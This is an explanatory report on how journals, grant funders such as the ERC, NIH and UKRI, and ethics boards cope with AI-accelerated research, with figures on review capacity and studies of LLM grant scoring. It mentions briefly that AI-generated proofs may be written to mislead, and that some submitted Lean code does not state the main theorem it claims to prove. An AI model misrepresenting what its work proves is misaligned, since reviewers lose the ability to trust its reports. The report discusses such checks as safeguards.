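The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* advises treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as if they might have been written to mislead. In the strictest check it describes, someone writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool then confirms that the submitted proof proves exactly that statement and relies only on permitted assumptions. The reviewer doesn't have to read the proof, however long it is, but must still read the statement carefully.

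Formal proofs used to take far too much work for ordinary papers. Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. Journals could plausibly start asking authors to do this before submission, which would spare reviewers much of the work of checking proofs.

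In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics but are deeply concerned by calls to do it as quickly as possible. They warn that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that the model spent an average of three hours on each result. A mathematician who spent one working day on each manuscript would need about three years to review them all.

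OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction used in the other two. About 45% of the 722 came with Lean code, according to Xena, but these three did not. A complete formal proof would have exposed the mistake before publication, just as Lean would reject k − m in the example above.

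A paper can come with Lean code that does not formally prove its main result. Xena finds that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, or 13%, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Xena's author had no reason to think that the remaining code would fail the recommended tests, but as of mid-November nobody had run those tests systematically.

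A mathematician can use a correctly stated, formally proved theorem without waiting for a journal or reading the proof. This removes much of what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the "trust bottleneck" in mathematics. But using a theorem this way doesn't help anyone understand why it is true. Benjamin Friedman, the mathematician who wrote the Proofs and Prompts article, believes results verified in Lean, but considers this an appeal to authority until he has studied a proof and convinced himself.

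*OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". Someone still has to work out which of the 372 groups contain ideas that other mathematicians can use, and Lean doesn't help with that.

### Computing time and experts' time

Money can buy most of the capacity needed for automatic checking. Xena's author tried to check Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of code, and quickly ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the check ran. Most papers need far less, and a journal that wanted ten times as many AI reviews could buy them within days.

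Checking a formal statement can take an expert much longer. Xena describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, whose statement alone depends on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its main statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November, Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. Once experts had checked the definitions, they could reuse them, so later theorems should take less work to check.

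Outside mathematics, a program can check that an analysis matches the data, but not that the laboratory labelled its samples correctly. A human reviewer usually can't tell from the paper either, and may have to wait for another laboratory to repeat the experiment.

In the near future, most journals can realistically expect AI to replace one human review per paper. A journal that uses three human reviewers could use two and an AI system, which would let the same experts handle 50% more papers. If submissions kept growing by 33% a year, as they recently did on ScholarOne, the extra capacity would last about seventeen months. A journal that went from two human reviewers to one would double its capacity, which would last about two and a half years, but it would depend on a single expert to notice whatever the AI missed.

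## Can funders assess the extra grant applications?

Funders can probably get through most of the extra applications by spending less expert time on each, but that won't let them fund more projects. Expert time and grant money are separate limits, and when AI helps researchers write more proposals, assessing them takes up more expert time without increasing the budget for awards.

Suppose a funder receives 1,000 applications a year, takes 180 days to decide on them and has money for 100 projects. If it cuts the delay to 90 days, it still funds 100 projects, but each starts three months sooner. Faster assessment may also free researchers' time. If every application gets three reviews of four hours each, reviewing takes 12,000 hours in total. Halving that would free about three and a half years of full-time work. But some ways of shortening the delay, such as finding reviewers more quickly,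 save none of those hours.

### The European Research Council's Starting Grants

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, offers early-career researchers Starting Grants of about €1.5 million over five years. The 2027 call closed in October 2026 with 7,710 applications, 60.4% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). In the table, the 2026 results come from the ERC (2026), and the budgets and planned number of grants come from Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026).

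| Call | Applications | Grants | Budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4,807 | 421 | €705 million | 8.8% |
| 2027 | 7,710 | 373 (planned) | €594 million | 4.8% |

Most of the fall in the success rate, the share of applications that receive funding, comes from the extra applications. If the ERC still had 421 grants to award, the rate would be 5.5%. If it had received only 4,807 applications for the 373 grants, the rate would be 7.8%. To keep the rate at 8.8%, the ERC would need to award about 675 grants, which would take roughly €480 million in additional funding that better reviewing cannot provide.

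Nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. Language models let applicants write and format proposals much faster, but the ERC cannot tell how much of the new material is AI-generated, its president, Maria Leptin, said, according to Daily Baltic. The ERC also changed who may apply. Researchers used to be eligible from two to seven years after their PhD, and can now apply up to ten years after it, which adds three year groups to the previous five. If people in those added years applied as often as everyone else, applications would increase by 60%, the whole of the rise. They probably apply less often, partly because previous Starting Grant winners cannot apply for another, according to the University of South Bohemia's *The ERC has published the 2027 Work Programme*.

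Demand was growing before the rules changed. Starting Grant applications rose by 13% and then 22% in the two previous calls, and applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. But applications for the mid-career Consolidator Grants fell slightly in 2026, which would be surprising if AI were increasing every kind of application. Cuts to national research budgets have led more people to apply to European funders, and some researchers in the United States now apply because they struggle to find funding at home.

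Amanda Crowfoot, who heads the European University Association, warned that when success rates fall below 5%, an application may no longer justify the time and money it takes to prepare. If each one takes a month, the 7,710 applications took about 640 years of work, or nearly 21 months per grant, up from about 11 the year before. If AI halved the writing time, the figure would fall to about ten months, and applicants as a group would have gained almost nothing compared with the year before.

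Applying may still be worthwhile for an individual researcher. A 4.8% chance of €1.5 million is worth about €70,000 in research money on average, a good return on two weeks' work. Low success rates may therefore discourage few people as long as applications take little work to write.

### Less time for each proposal

The ERC has 91 panels, which each meet twice a year, first to draw up a shortlist and then to interview and rank applicants. Panels used to handle 50 to 150 proposals each, and some now have more than 250, according to Leptin (2026), in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*, an open letter from April. The ERC has added panel members, but she explains that a panel can only grow so large and still function as a group. Each panel also has only a week per meeting. In 40 hours of discussion, a panel could spend 24 minutes on each proposal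 if it had 100, but less than ten minutes if it had 250.

The ERC has responded by reducing the review each application gets. *Changes to the ERC evaluation procedures* (Leptin, 2025) describes a cut from four readers per proposal to three, the legal minimum, except for interdisciplinary or unusually complex work. Panels also no longer have to discuss a proposal if every reader gave the project 3.5 or less out of 5. The ERC expects this to remove about 30% of proposals from discussion. Of the 23,459 past applications it checked, only 34 with such low scores reached the second step, and none of them won a grant.

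The rule therefore seems unlikely to change many decisions. It can't show that the low-scoring ideas were poor, because the panels that rejected them had seen the same scores. Requiring only one high mark does protect proposals that readers disagree about, and Leptin notes that some people think these are more likely to lead to breakthroughs.

Reading takes panels the most time, and skipping discussions doesn't reduce it. The 2025 call drew about 3,900 Starting Grant applications, which required roughly 15,800 readings at four readers per application. With three readers per application, the 7,710 applications require about 23,100 readings, nearly 50% more. Reviewers who spoke to Science|Business after applications surged in 2025 were under strain but still able to cope. One described sorting 20 to 25 proposals at the first stage and reading perhaps eight in greater depth at the second.

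A funder can also ask for a short application first. In the ERC's first call, in 2007, researchers submitted eight pages, and the ERC invited only 559 to write a full proposal. The success rate was 3.4%, lower than the rate expected now, but most unsuccessful applicants had spent less time on their applications. The ERC dropped this arrangement because decisions took too long, and Leptin says it would be unmanageable with today's four major calls a year.

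### Limiting the number of applications

In April 2026 the ERC decided to make unsuccessful applicants wait a year longer before reapplying. Leptin wrote in her letter that restricting applications was the only remaining way to reduce the burden on reviewers. After researchers objected, the ERC reversed the decision on 29 April for grants to individual researchers but kept some of the restrictions for team grants, according to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*. Such waits become harder to justify as success rates fall, because a funder that turns down 95 of every 100 applications will shut out many people who had good proposals.

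The NIH instead limits each lead researcher to six applications a year. It set the limit after receiving more than 40 applications from one researcher in a single round. The limit took effect on 25 September 2025 and exempts training and conference grants, as Ohio State University's *Annual limit on applications and AI use in grant proposals* explains. Under the same policy, the NIH will not treat a proposal substantially developed by AI as the applicant's original work, and may find it non-compliant. Enforcing this will be difficult if the NIH can't measure AI use any better than the ERC can, and a researcher could also have AI produce the plan and then rewrite it in her own words.

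A limit of six applications a year is generous, and the NIH said relatively few researchers exceed it. The limit would have kept out at least 34 of the 40 applications from that one researcher. But if 10,000 researchers each went from two applications a year to four, the NIH would have 20,000 more to assess without anyone reaching the limit.

An application counts against every lead researcher named on it, but not against co-investigators, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025). A laboratory with three people able to lead projects could therefore submit 18 a year. The rule first applied to the NIH advisory councils' January 2026 round, so its first full year isn't over and annual totals can't yet show its effect. Later totals will be hard to interpret because of the NIH's new way of budgeting for grants, since a lower success rate could discourage applicants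 or make them apply more often.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's national research funder, prefers to make universities help limit the number of applications. It aims to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, with a target of 90 days for bids on topics that applicants choose themselves, according to *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (Times Higher Education, 2026). In September UKRI (2026) announced eight measures to speed up decisions and adapt to generative AI. One is more active demand management, which means limiting how many applications a funder receives, usually by capping the number from each institution. One recent UKRI competition allowed each organisation to lead only one application, according to *the challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026).

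Institutional caps move part of the work to universities, which may have less experience of choosing between proposals. If ten researchers at each of 50 universities want to apply and each university may submit two applications, UKRI assesses 100 applications instead of 500, but the universities have to assess all 500. The total work falls only if they do this more quickly than UKRI would. The third-best proposal at a strong university may also be better than the best at a weaker one, and UKRI would never see it. A funder also has to guess where it will need a cap. UKRI's notice for one fellowship competition says it may start to limit numbers if it receives more applications than it can assess.

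UKRI also plans larger and longer awards in the part of its budget reserved for government and societal priorities. Chris McDonald, the science minister, has described funding competitions as a "value-destroying activity", and larger awards would mean fewer competitions. But £100 million can pay for 100 awards of £1 million or 20 of £5 million. With 1,000 applicants in both cases, the larger awards would reduce the success rate from 10% to 2%, and each mistaken award would cost five times as much. Salmon quotes Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, who says that in the humanities and social sciences "bigger isn't always better".

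### Asking applicants to review each other

In distributed peer review, applicants review each other's proposals. Each applicant might agree to score six other proposals, and the funder would combine the scores into a ranking. If applications double, so does the number of reviewers. UKRI calls earlier trials by two of its research councils promising and intends to make more use of the method in suitable competitions with many applicants.

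The obvious drawback is that applicants are judging their rivals. Suppose an applicant could eliminate all six of the proposals she scores. In a competition with 200 applicants and 20 grants, 194 applicants would remain, and her own chance would rise from 10% to only about 10.3%. With 12 applicants and three grants, it would rise from 25% to 50%. In practice one low score seldom eliminates a proposal, so the temptation to mark rivals down is weaker than in these examples, but the method clearly suits large competitions better than small ones.

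Applicants also see their competitors' unpublished ideas, and first-time applicants may have little experience of reviewing. A busy applicant might have AI write all six reviews.

### Staff triage, interviews and track records

UKRI is testing triage by its own staff, who could reject applications before any expert reads them. This would save the most expert time per rejected proposal. The ERC can easily identify its low-scoring proposals because three specialists have already read them, but generalists at UKRI would have to decide without expert reviews. Staff can reliably spot an application that breaks the rules or falls outside the competition's scope. They will find it harder to tell an unusual idea from a bad one, especially now that AI can make both read well.

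For higher-risk awards, UKRI will use interviews or other in-person checks. Applicants who don't understand their AI-written proposals will struggle to answer questions about them. But interviews take up the time that the other measures are meant to save. A hundred half-hour interviews with a panel of five would use 250 hours of expert time, not counting preparation. Interviews may also favour confident speakers over applicants with better plans.

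UKRI's two remaining measures are less specific. The first gives the people who run its programmes more freedom to choose how to assess applications. A small competition can then use a lighter process, but applicants may face different rules each time. The second tests scoring that weighs excellence against each competition's aims. Explicit weights make the trade-off visible, but somebody still has to decide how much excellence to give up for a strategic aim.

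*AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) discusses a suggestion by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon that funders focus less on the proposal and more on the team and its previous work. A track record is harder to produce with a language model than a polished proposal, but it also depends on earlier funding. Trattner and LaRosa cite a Dutch study of early-career applicants with nearly identical review scores on either side of a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, those who narrowly won received more than twice as much later funding as those who narrowly lost, partly because the losers were less likely to apply again. The study did not find that better research from the first grant explained the gap.

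Rees and Wilsdon recognise the problem and suggest protected funding. Trattner and LaRosa propose adding small preparation grants for good questions that still lack data or partners, but funders would then have to assess those applications too.

### Partial lotteries

When reviewers can't reliably rank the applications near the cut-off, a funder can choose among them at random. LSE's *Fundable but not funded* (2016) describes a proposal by Fang and Casadevall for a lottery among applications that reviewers consider worth funding. For example, reviewers might find that 200 of 1,000 applications are worth funding when there is money for only 48. The funder would draw 48 of the 200, giving each a 24% chance. Reviewers would not need to rank the 200, but they would still have to read all 1,000 applications.

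Two British funders, the British Academy and the Natural Environment Research Council, decided to award some grants by lottery mainly to reduce bias towards established researchers, according to Equality by Lot (2022), a blog about random selection. The blog cites an experiment in which reviewers assessed a paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a novice. When reviewers saw only the novice's name, 65% rejected the paper, compared with 23% when they saw only the laureate's. A lottery removes this bias from the final selection, but not from the initial screening that decides which applications enter the draw.

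Physics World describes a scheme that combines jury selection with a lottery. Staff first select 120 to 140 projects. A jury of scientists who don't know the applicants' identities chooses 15 to 20 of them, and a lottery chooses another 15 to 20. Because both groups come from the same pool, the funder could compare their results to see how much the jury's judgement added. But with at most 20 projects in each group per round, the funder would need several rounds to detect anything smaller than a very large difference.

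Neither scheme shows that lotteries produce better research. The stronger argument for lotteries is that they save time on distinctions reviewers can't make well. One objection is that applicants lose comments that might improve their next attempt. Another is that if AI makes proposals easy to write and can get mediocre ideas past the first sorting, applicants can improve their chances by submitting several. A funder that uses a lottery therefore also needs a limit such as the ERC's, which normally allows one proposal per applicant.

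### Can AI score the proposals?

UKRI will start using AI in assessment with a retrospective trial that compares AI's conclusions about past applications with the decisions people made. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) have already run a test of this kind in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, using 2,267 applications made in 2023 to two UKRI councils, one for economic and social research and one for engineering and physical sciences.

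To keep the applications confidential, the researchers had to work in a secure system that UKRI had cut off from the internet. They used six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. They gave the models only the sections on each project's vision and approach. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, scored every application ten times with differently worded instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

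All the models gave higher average scores than the human reviewers, and their scores varied less, so Thelwall and colleagues compared rankings. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, Gemma's correlation with individual reviewers averaged 0.19, while the reviewers' correlation with each other was 0.24. Gemma was therefore only slightly worse at predicting a reviewer's opinion than another reviewer was, mostly because the reviewers agreed so little. Using Gemma's scores to pick the better of two proposals would match the reviewers' average 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

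These figures also allow a rough estimate of the effect of replacing a reviewer with the model. The estimate assumes that every score combines a view of quality that reviewers share with individual quirks that are independent of each other. Two reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24 then each correlate with the shared view at √0.24, or 0.49, and Gemma correlates with it at 0.19/0.49, or 0.39. Averaging several scores cancels some of the quirks.

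| Who scores each proposal | Correlation with the shared view |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B alone | 0.39 |
| One reviewer | 0.49 |
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and Gemma | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

On these assumptions, replacing one of three reviewers with Gemma loses less accuracy than dropping that reviewer. If ERC reviewers agree about as much as the British ones, going from four reviewers to three loses a similar amount of accuracy. The estimate for Gemma is probably too favorable, because the same quirks would affect its assessment of every application.

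The model did much worse at the panel stage, where its scores had a correlation of 0.14 with those of individual panel members, against 0.38 between the members themselves. Panellists had read the reviewers' scores and comments beforehand, which probably brought their opinions closer together, and they scored only proposals that had passed the first round. Thelwall and colleagues consider the model too weak to replace experts at this stage, but think it might help find the weakest proposals or replace one of the first reviewers.

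In an earlier test on Swedish medical applications from 1994, Sandström and Thelwall (2026, *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*) got the best correlation with reviewers, 0.33, when they gave Gemma only the titles and summaries. Adding the full text lowered the correlation. The sample was small, but if the result holds, the model's scores may have reflected how applicants presented their ideas more than how they planned to carry them out.

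Gemma 3 27B was far from the strongest model of 2026, and much more capable systems have matched good human reviewers in some tests on scientific papers. The study therefore gives a low estimate of what AI could do with grants. But even a model that perfectly predicted the reviewers' shared view could reach a correlation of only 0.49 with a single reviewer, so better models will not score much higher on this test. To show that an AI system chooses better projects than a panel does, a funder would have to fund some of the system's choices and follow the results for years.

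### When AI rejected half the proposals

CRANE, a network of academics that UKRI supports, used an AI tool to reject half the proposals in a cybersecurity funding call before any person had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE agreed in October to reassess all the applications after researchers protested. Repeating the review has probably taken up much of the time the network had hoped to save.

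CRANE's tool may have been much better than Gemma, but Gemma's results give an idea of the risk of losing proposals that reviewers rate highly. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, rejecting the half of proposals that Gemma scored lowest would eliminate about a third of the reviewers' top tenth. Rejecting only the lowest-scoring fifth would eliminate about 9% of that top tenth.

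The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" also uses AI to find proposals that are unlikely to succeed, but people quickly check each one before the foundation rejects it. If the AI marked 500 of 1,000 applications for rejection, a ten-minute check of each would take about 83 hours, while three four-hour reviews of each would take 6,000. The check is much less useful if the checkers tend to trust the AI, so the foundation would do well to mix in some proposals that the AI had rated highly and see whether the checkers notice.

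## Would ethics boards hold up AI-accelerated research?

Ethics boards would probably delay AI-accelerated research by weeks rather than years, and most US studies on people don't go before a full board. The delay would matter most for quick, low-risk studies, where approval could become the longest stage once AI has shortened the others.

### Three levels of review

A US university sorts studies mainly by how much they could harm the people taking part. University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* (2026) describes three levels:

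- **Exempt:** The study fits one of the exemptions in the federal rules, as an anonymous survey of adults usually does. Experienced staff confirm this without involving the board.
- **Expedited:** The risk is no more than minimal, roughly that of daily life or a routine check-up. Taking a small blood sample from healthy adults is a typical example. At least one board member reviews the study.
- **Full board:** The risk is more than minimal, as in most trials of new drugs. The board discusses the study at a meeting.

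Full-board review is rare at many universities. The University of Colorado's Colorado Springs campus handled 67% of reviews as exempt, 23% as expedited and only 3% at a full board (UCCS, *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2026*, 2026). The shares were similar at Indiana University, which received 1,687 new exempt studies, 446 expedited ones and 129 (about 6%) for the full board between July 2024 and March 2025 (*Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report*).

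### How long approval takes

AAHRPP (2022), which accredits ethics-review programmes, publishes median approval times for the academic organisations it has accredited. Individual institutions publish their own, including Boston University (*IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction*, 2026), Mount Sinai (*IRB Annual Dashboard 2025*) and UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas.

| Median days to approval | Full board | Expedited | Exempt |
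|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited academic organisations, 2021 (AAHRPP) | 43.5 | 22 | 12 |
| Indiana University, January to March 2025 | 23 | 17 | 11 |
| Boston University medical campus, third quarter of 2026 | 22 | 5 | 7 |
| Mount Sinai, 2025 | 73 | 45 | not given |
| UT Southwestern, December 2024 | 65 | 51 | 22 |

These figures are only roughly comparable. AAHRPP's 2021 figures count from when an application was complete, while Mount Sinai's count from submission. Some samples are also small. Boston University's full-board median comes from nine studies, whose reviews took between 1 and 109 days.

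Much of the delay comes after the board first reviews a study. In AAHRPP's data, a full board first reviewed a complete application after a median of 14 days, but approval took 43.5 days. In between, researchers respond to the board's questions and revise their documents, and the board or its staff check the changes. The University of Minnesota receives 600 to 700 of these responses a month on top of its ordinary submissions.

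Mount Sinai records who has each application each day. Full-board applications took an average of 93 days in 2025, of which 44 were with the ethics office and board and 49 were with researchers, trial sponsors and other offices that had to sign off. Expedited applications spent 26 days with the ethics office and board and 38 with the other parties. At Boston University, the median full-board application spent 21 days with the ethics office and one with the researchers. Slow replies therefore cause much of the delay at some institutions but little of it at others.

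Reviews by offices other than the ethics board can cause long delays. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) analysed 807 trials at five University of California campuses. At two campuses, half the trials needed at least three extra reviews, such as a biosafety check or an analysis of which costs insurance would cover. The median approval there took 85 days, compared with 58 days at the other three, where 15% of trials needed that many reviews.

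Many trials would still have to wait to open even if ethics approval were instant. Caligiuri and colleagues cite an earlier study of cancer trials in which the ethics board accounted for less than a quarter of the time needed to open a trial. *Assessment of North American Clinical Research Site Performance* found that about half of heart-trial sites got their regulatory approvals before their contracts, and that these sites needed another 46 days for the contracts. Faster approval would not have opened these sites any sooner.

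### Could boards handle more studies?

More applications would probably lengthen the wait for approval if staffing stayed the same. Caligiuri and colleagues found that approval took longer where each staff member had more protocols to handle. They also found large differences between boards at the same university, where three of the 15 boards produced 82% of the unusually slow committee reviews but handled only 30% of the studies.

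The median approval time fell from 103 days in the study's first quarter to 62 by the third, which Caligiuri and colleagues take as a sign that monthly feedback helps. Some of the fall is probably due to how the study selected trials. It included only those that a board both received and approved during 2014, so a trial submitted in August counted only if it was approved within about five months.

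Adding staff is fairly cheap. The median academic organisation in AAHRPP's data had 9.5 ethics board staff for 1,721 active studies and spent $670,000 a year on its boards, about a seventh of the FDA's fee for one full drug application. Recruiting board members is harder, because only about a third of organisations pay their own employees for serving. More money would therefore mostly be enough to handle a surge in exempt studies, but a surge in full-board studies would require more unpaid expert time, which journals are also short of.

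The Covid-19 pandemic gave ethics boards some practice in handling a surge of submissions. According to *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*, the boards sampled received a substantial number of new protocols and handled the vast majority through the exempt and expedited routes. They also held extra meetings and reviewed Covid-19 studies first, but prioritizing some studies doesn't help if every laboratory has more to submit.

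### One trial, many boards

Each hospital in a trial used to ask its own board for approval, so boards often repeated one another's work and sometimes contradicted one another. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a single quality-improvement study at 14 sites. Thirteen boards reviewed it independently. The study received expedited review at 12 sites and went to a full board meeting at two. The sites took 45 days to submit the study, longer than the average of 14 days the boards took to approve it.

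Approval times for the same study can vary widely between ethics boards. *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol* reports a median approval time of 114 days for a study that only observed patients with brain injuries. The fastest approvals took one day and the slowest took 535. A study can usually start at the hospitals that have approved it, so the slowest boards delay the end of recruitment more than the start.

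The United States now requires a single ethics board to review most federally funded research at more than one site. This should raise capacity even if it doesn't shorten the wait, since one board does the work that 13 did in Patel's example. But the other institutions still have to agree to rely on that board and tell it about local laws and patients. Indiana University handled 1,490 submissions about such arrangements in nine months.

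Evidence that the rule saves time is weak. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, concluded that many of the expected benefits had not appeared and that many people felt the rule had shifted or increased their work. Institutions also lacked the systems to test whether trials were starting sooner. At Mount Sinai, studies that relied on an outside board took a median of 82 days in 2025, compared with 73 for studies reviewed by its own full board, though the two groups of studies may have differed greatly.

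A university cancer trials office compared 41 studies reviewed by commercial ethics boards with 41 reviewed by the university's own. Start-up took 79 working days under the commercial boards and 114 under the university's, according to the comparison, which the Association of American Cancer Institutes published. The studies were not randomly assigned, so the commercial boards may have received simpler ones.

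A central review saves more time when it replaces local reviews instead of preceding them. In the European brain-injury study, the median time was 98 days where one approval covered a whole country and 189 days where other hospitals also needed an extensive local review. According to *ACTIV trials*, US Covid-19 trials had a similar problem because many sites kept their own review requirements despite using a single board.

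Researchers still disagree about whether boards delay trials. Min-Fu Tsan argues that no data show a delay and that the single-board rule has solved the problem of multiple reviews. Pearce (2026), in *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”*, replies that the rule leaves out most industry trials and all single-site studies, and cites a "Real-Time IRB" study in which turnaround fell from 63 days to 18.8. That is good evidence that boards can work faster, but a trial would start 44 days earlier only if its contracts and other approvals were ready too.

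### The UK's combined review

Unlike in the US, a company or university that wants to run a drug trial in the UK sends one application, which an ethics committee and the medicines regulator review together. The UK first piloted this combined review in 2018 and fully launched it in 2022, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*.

The combined review takes an average of 41 days, less than half as long as a few years ago, according to the Health Research Authority's *New UK clinical trials regulations now in force* (2026). The time to set up a trial fell from 169 days to 122. If the 122 days include the review, about two-thirds of the set-up time goes to other steps.

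New UK rules for clinical trials took effect on 28 April 2026. Hogan Lovells' *UK clinical trials* puts the time limit for a decision at 30 days, or 14 for early trials in healthy volunteers. Some changes to a running trial are now approved automatically unless reviewers raise concerns within 14 days. As with the FDA's 30-day rule, overloaded reviewers could then become less careful.

### What AI would add

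AI could lead to more studies on people because it may suggest more treatments to test and because AI products themselves need testing on patients. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* describes a trial of a chatbot for people with kidney disease. The trial needed approval at three clinical sites and a university. An earlier phase, which used posts from an online community, was exempt because the posts did not identify anyone.

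AI also makes old medical records more useful. *An Automated, Contamination-Controlled VQA Benchmark for Evaluating Vision-Language Models* used patient records to test how well AI reads cancer scans. A University of California board had to approve the work, but it waived the usual requirement for patients' consent. Such studies need no new patients, so a laboratory with AI agents could plausibly propose dozens a year.

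Many studies of AI need no ethics approval because they have no human subjects. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tested only language models. Proving a theorem or writing a faster sorting routine doesn't need approval either. But borderline cases take up some of the ethics office's time. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared AI systems' choices with those of doctors who answered a survey, and Harvard Medical School's board reviewed the study before ruling that it was not human subjects research.

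Animal experiments go to a different committee. Florida State University's *ACUC Review Time Data* (2026) lists targets of under 37 days for a new protocol that needs full committee review and under 30 days for one that a designated member can review.

New studies also create work for years afterwards. Of the 9,363 submissions Mount Sinai received for its own review in 2025, only 1,158 were new studies. Most of the others were changes to existing studies and periodic reviews of them. If the number of new studies per year doubled permanently, the office's workload would keep rising after the initial jump, as researchers submitted changes and renewals for each year's studies.

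Mount Sinai's new studies fell by about 5% in 2025 and its total submissions by about 4%, so no surge is visible there yet. One hospital system is weak evidence about the whole country, and AI may affect surveys and data studies elsewhere before it affects hospital trials.

An ethics board can become more of an obstacle even if its workload never grows. Suppose a survey project takes a year, including 22 days for expedited approval, or 6% of the total. If AI made everything else ten times faster, the project would take 56 days, and approval would take up 39% of that time. AI would shorten a drug trial much less, because patients would still have to take the drug and doctors would still have to observe the effects.

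### Can AI help the boards?

There is little evidence on AI tools for ethics review. The tests mostly measure whether a model can find information in documents, and they used models much weaker than the best of late 2026.

In *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to extract key points from Japanese trial protocols and consent forms. They ran each task ten times. GPT-4o reported the study's aims and background fully correctly in eight runs, compared with three for GPT-4. It reported the design, risks and benefits fully correctly in all ten. One person assessed the answers and did not compare them with a human board's review.

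When given detailed instructions, GPT-4o listed the same two benefits to patients every time, both of which the protocol described explicitly, but with ordinary instructions it listed between three and eight. A padded list could make a dangerous trial look more worthwhile to a board. The experiment didn't test whether a model would notice a risk that the researchers had left out of the protocol.

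*Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* tested whether AI could tell from a consent form how researchers may reuse a trial's data. GPT-4.1 answered correctly about 82% of the time at the best setting. If a decision depended on five such answers and the errors were independent, all five would be correct about 36% of the time. Someone would still have to check the form, though the tool could help by pointing to the relevant passages.

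Models sometimes miss crucial ethical issues, according to tests by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan cited in *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype AI adviser for the social sciences and humanities. Asking a specific follow-up question, such as how the researchers should design the consent form, generally fixed this. Boards could put such questions in a standard checklist, but checklists are least useful for new risks.

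In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) call ethics approval the most human-centred part of biomedical research at present. Even in their most advanced scenario, people give the final sign-off, while AI prepares the documents and predicts which approvals a study needs. There is good reason to keep people in that role, because a board decides what risks other people may be asked to take, and patients may reasonably want somebody to be answerable for that decision. A US board must also have at least five members, and an AI model cannot count as one of them.

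The usual reply is that much of the process is checking forms, and the California data partly support this. Multi-site trials took a median of 63 days to approve, including about 24 days before the application reached the committee. If AI eliminated those 24 days, approval might take about 39 days. The real saving would be smaller, because some of that time went on biosafety and insurance reviews.

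AI would be easiest to introduce for exempt studies, since staff already decide them without the board. These are also the majority of new studies, so saving even a little time on each would free a lot of staff time. The main danger is that AI could wrongly class a risky study as exempt, and no board member would see it. If 1% of Indiana University's 1,687 exempt studies were wrongly classed, about 17 would miss the review they needed. Staff could reduce this danger by personally checking any study that involves children, patients or sensitive data.

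Researchers could also use AI to check their applications before submitting them. A tool that spotted a missing consent form or an unexplained blood test would spare both sides a round of questions, and the board would still make every decision. At Mount Sinai, where more than half the wait for approval occurs outside the ethics office, this could save more time than giving the same tool to the board.

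## How much of a new drug's timeline is regulatory review?

Regulatory review takes about one of the 15 or 16 years between the start of research on a successful drug and its approval, and trials in people take about nine. But regulators also decide what those trials have to show, so regulation can add years even when the review is quick.

### From the laboratory to approval

Companies usually test a drug in people in three phases. Phase 1 trials mainly check its safety and dose in a small group. Phase 2 trials test for early signs that it works in patients, and phase 3 trials measure its benefits and risks in many more patients.

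| Stage | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years |
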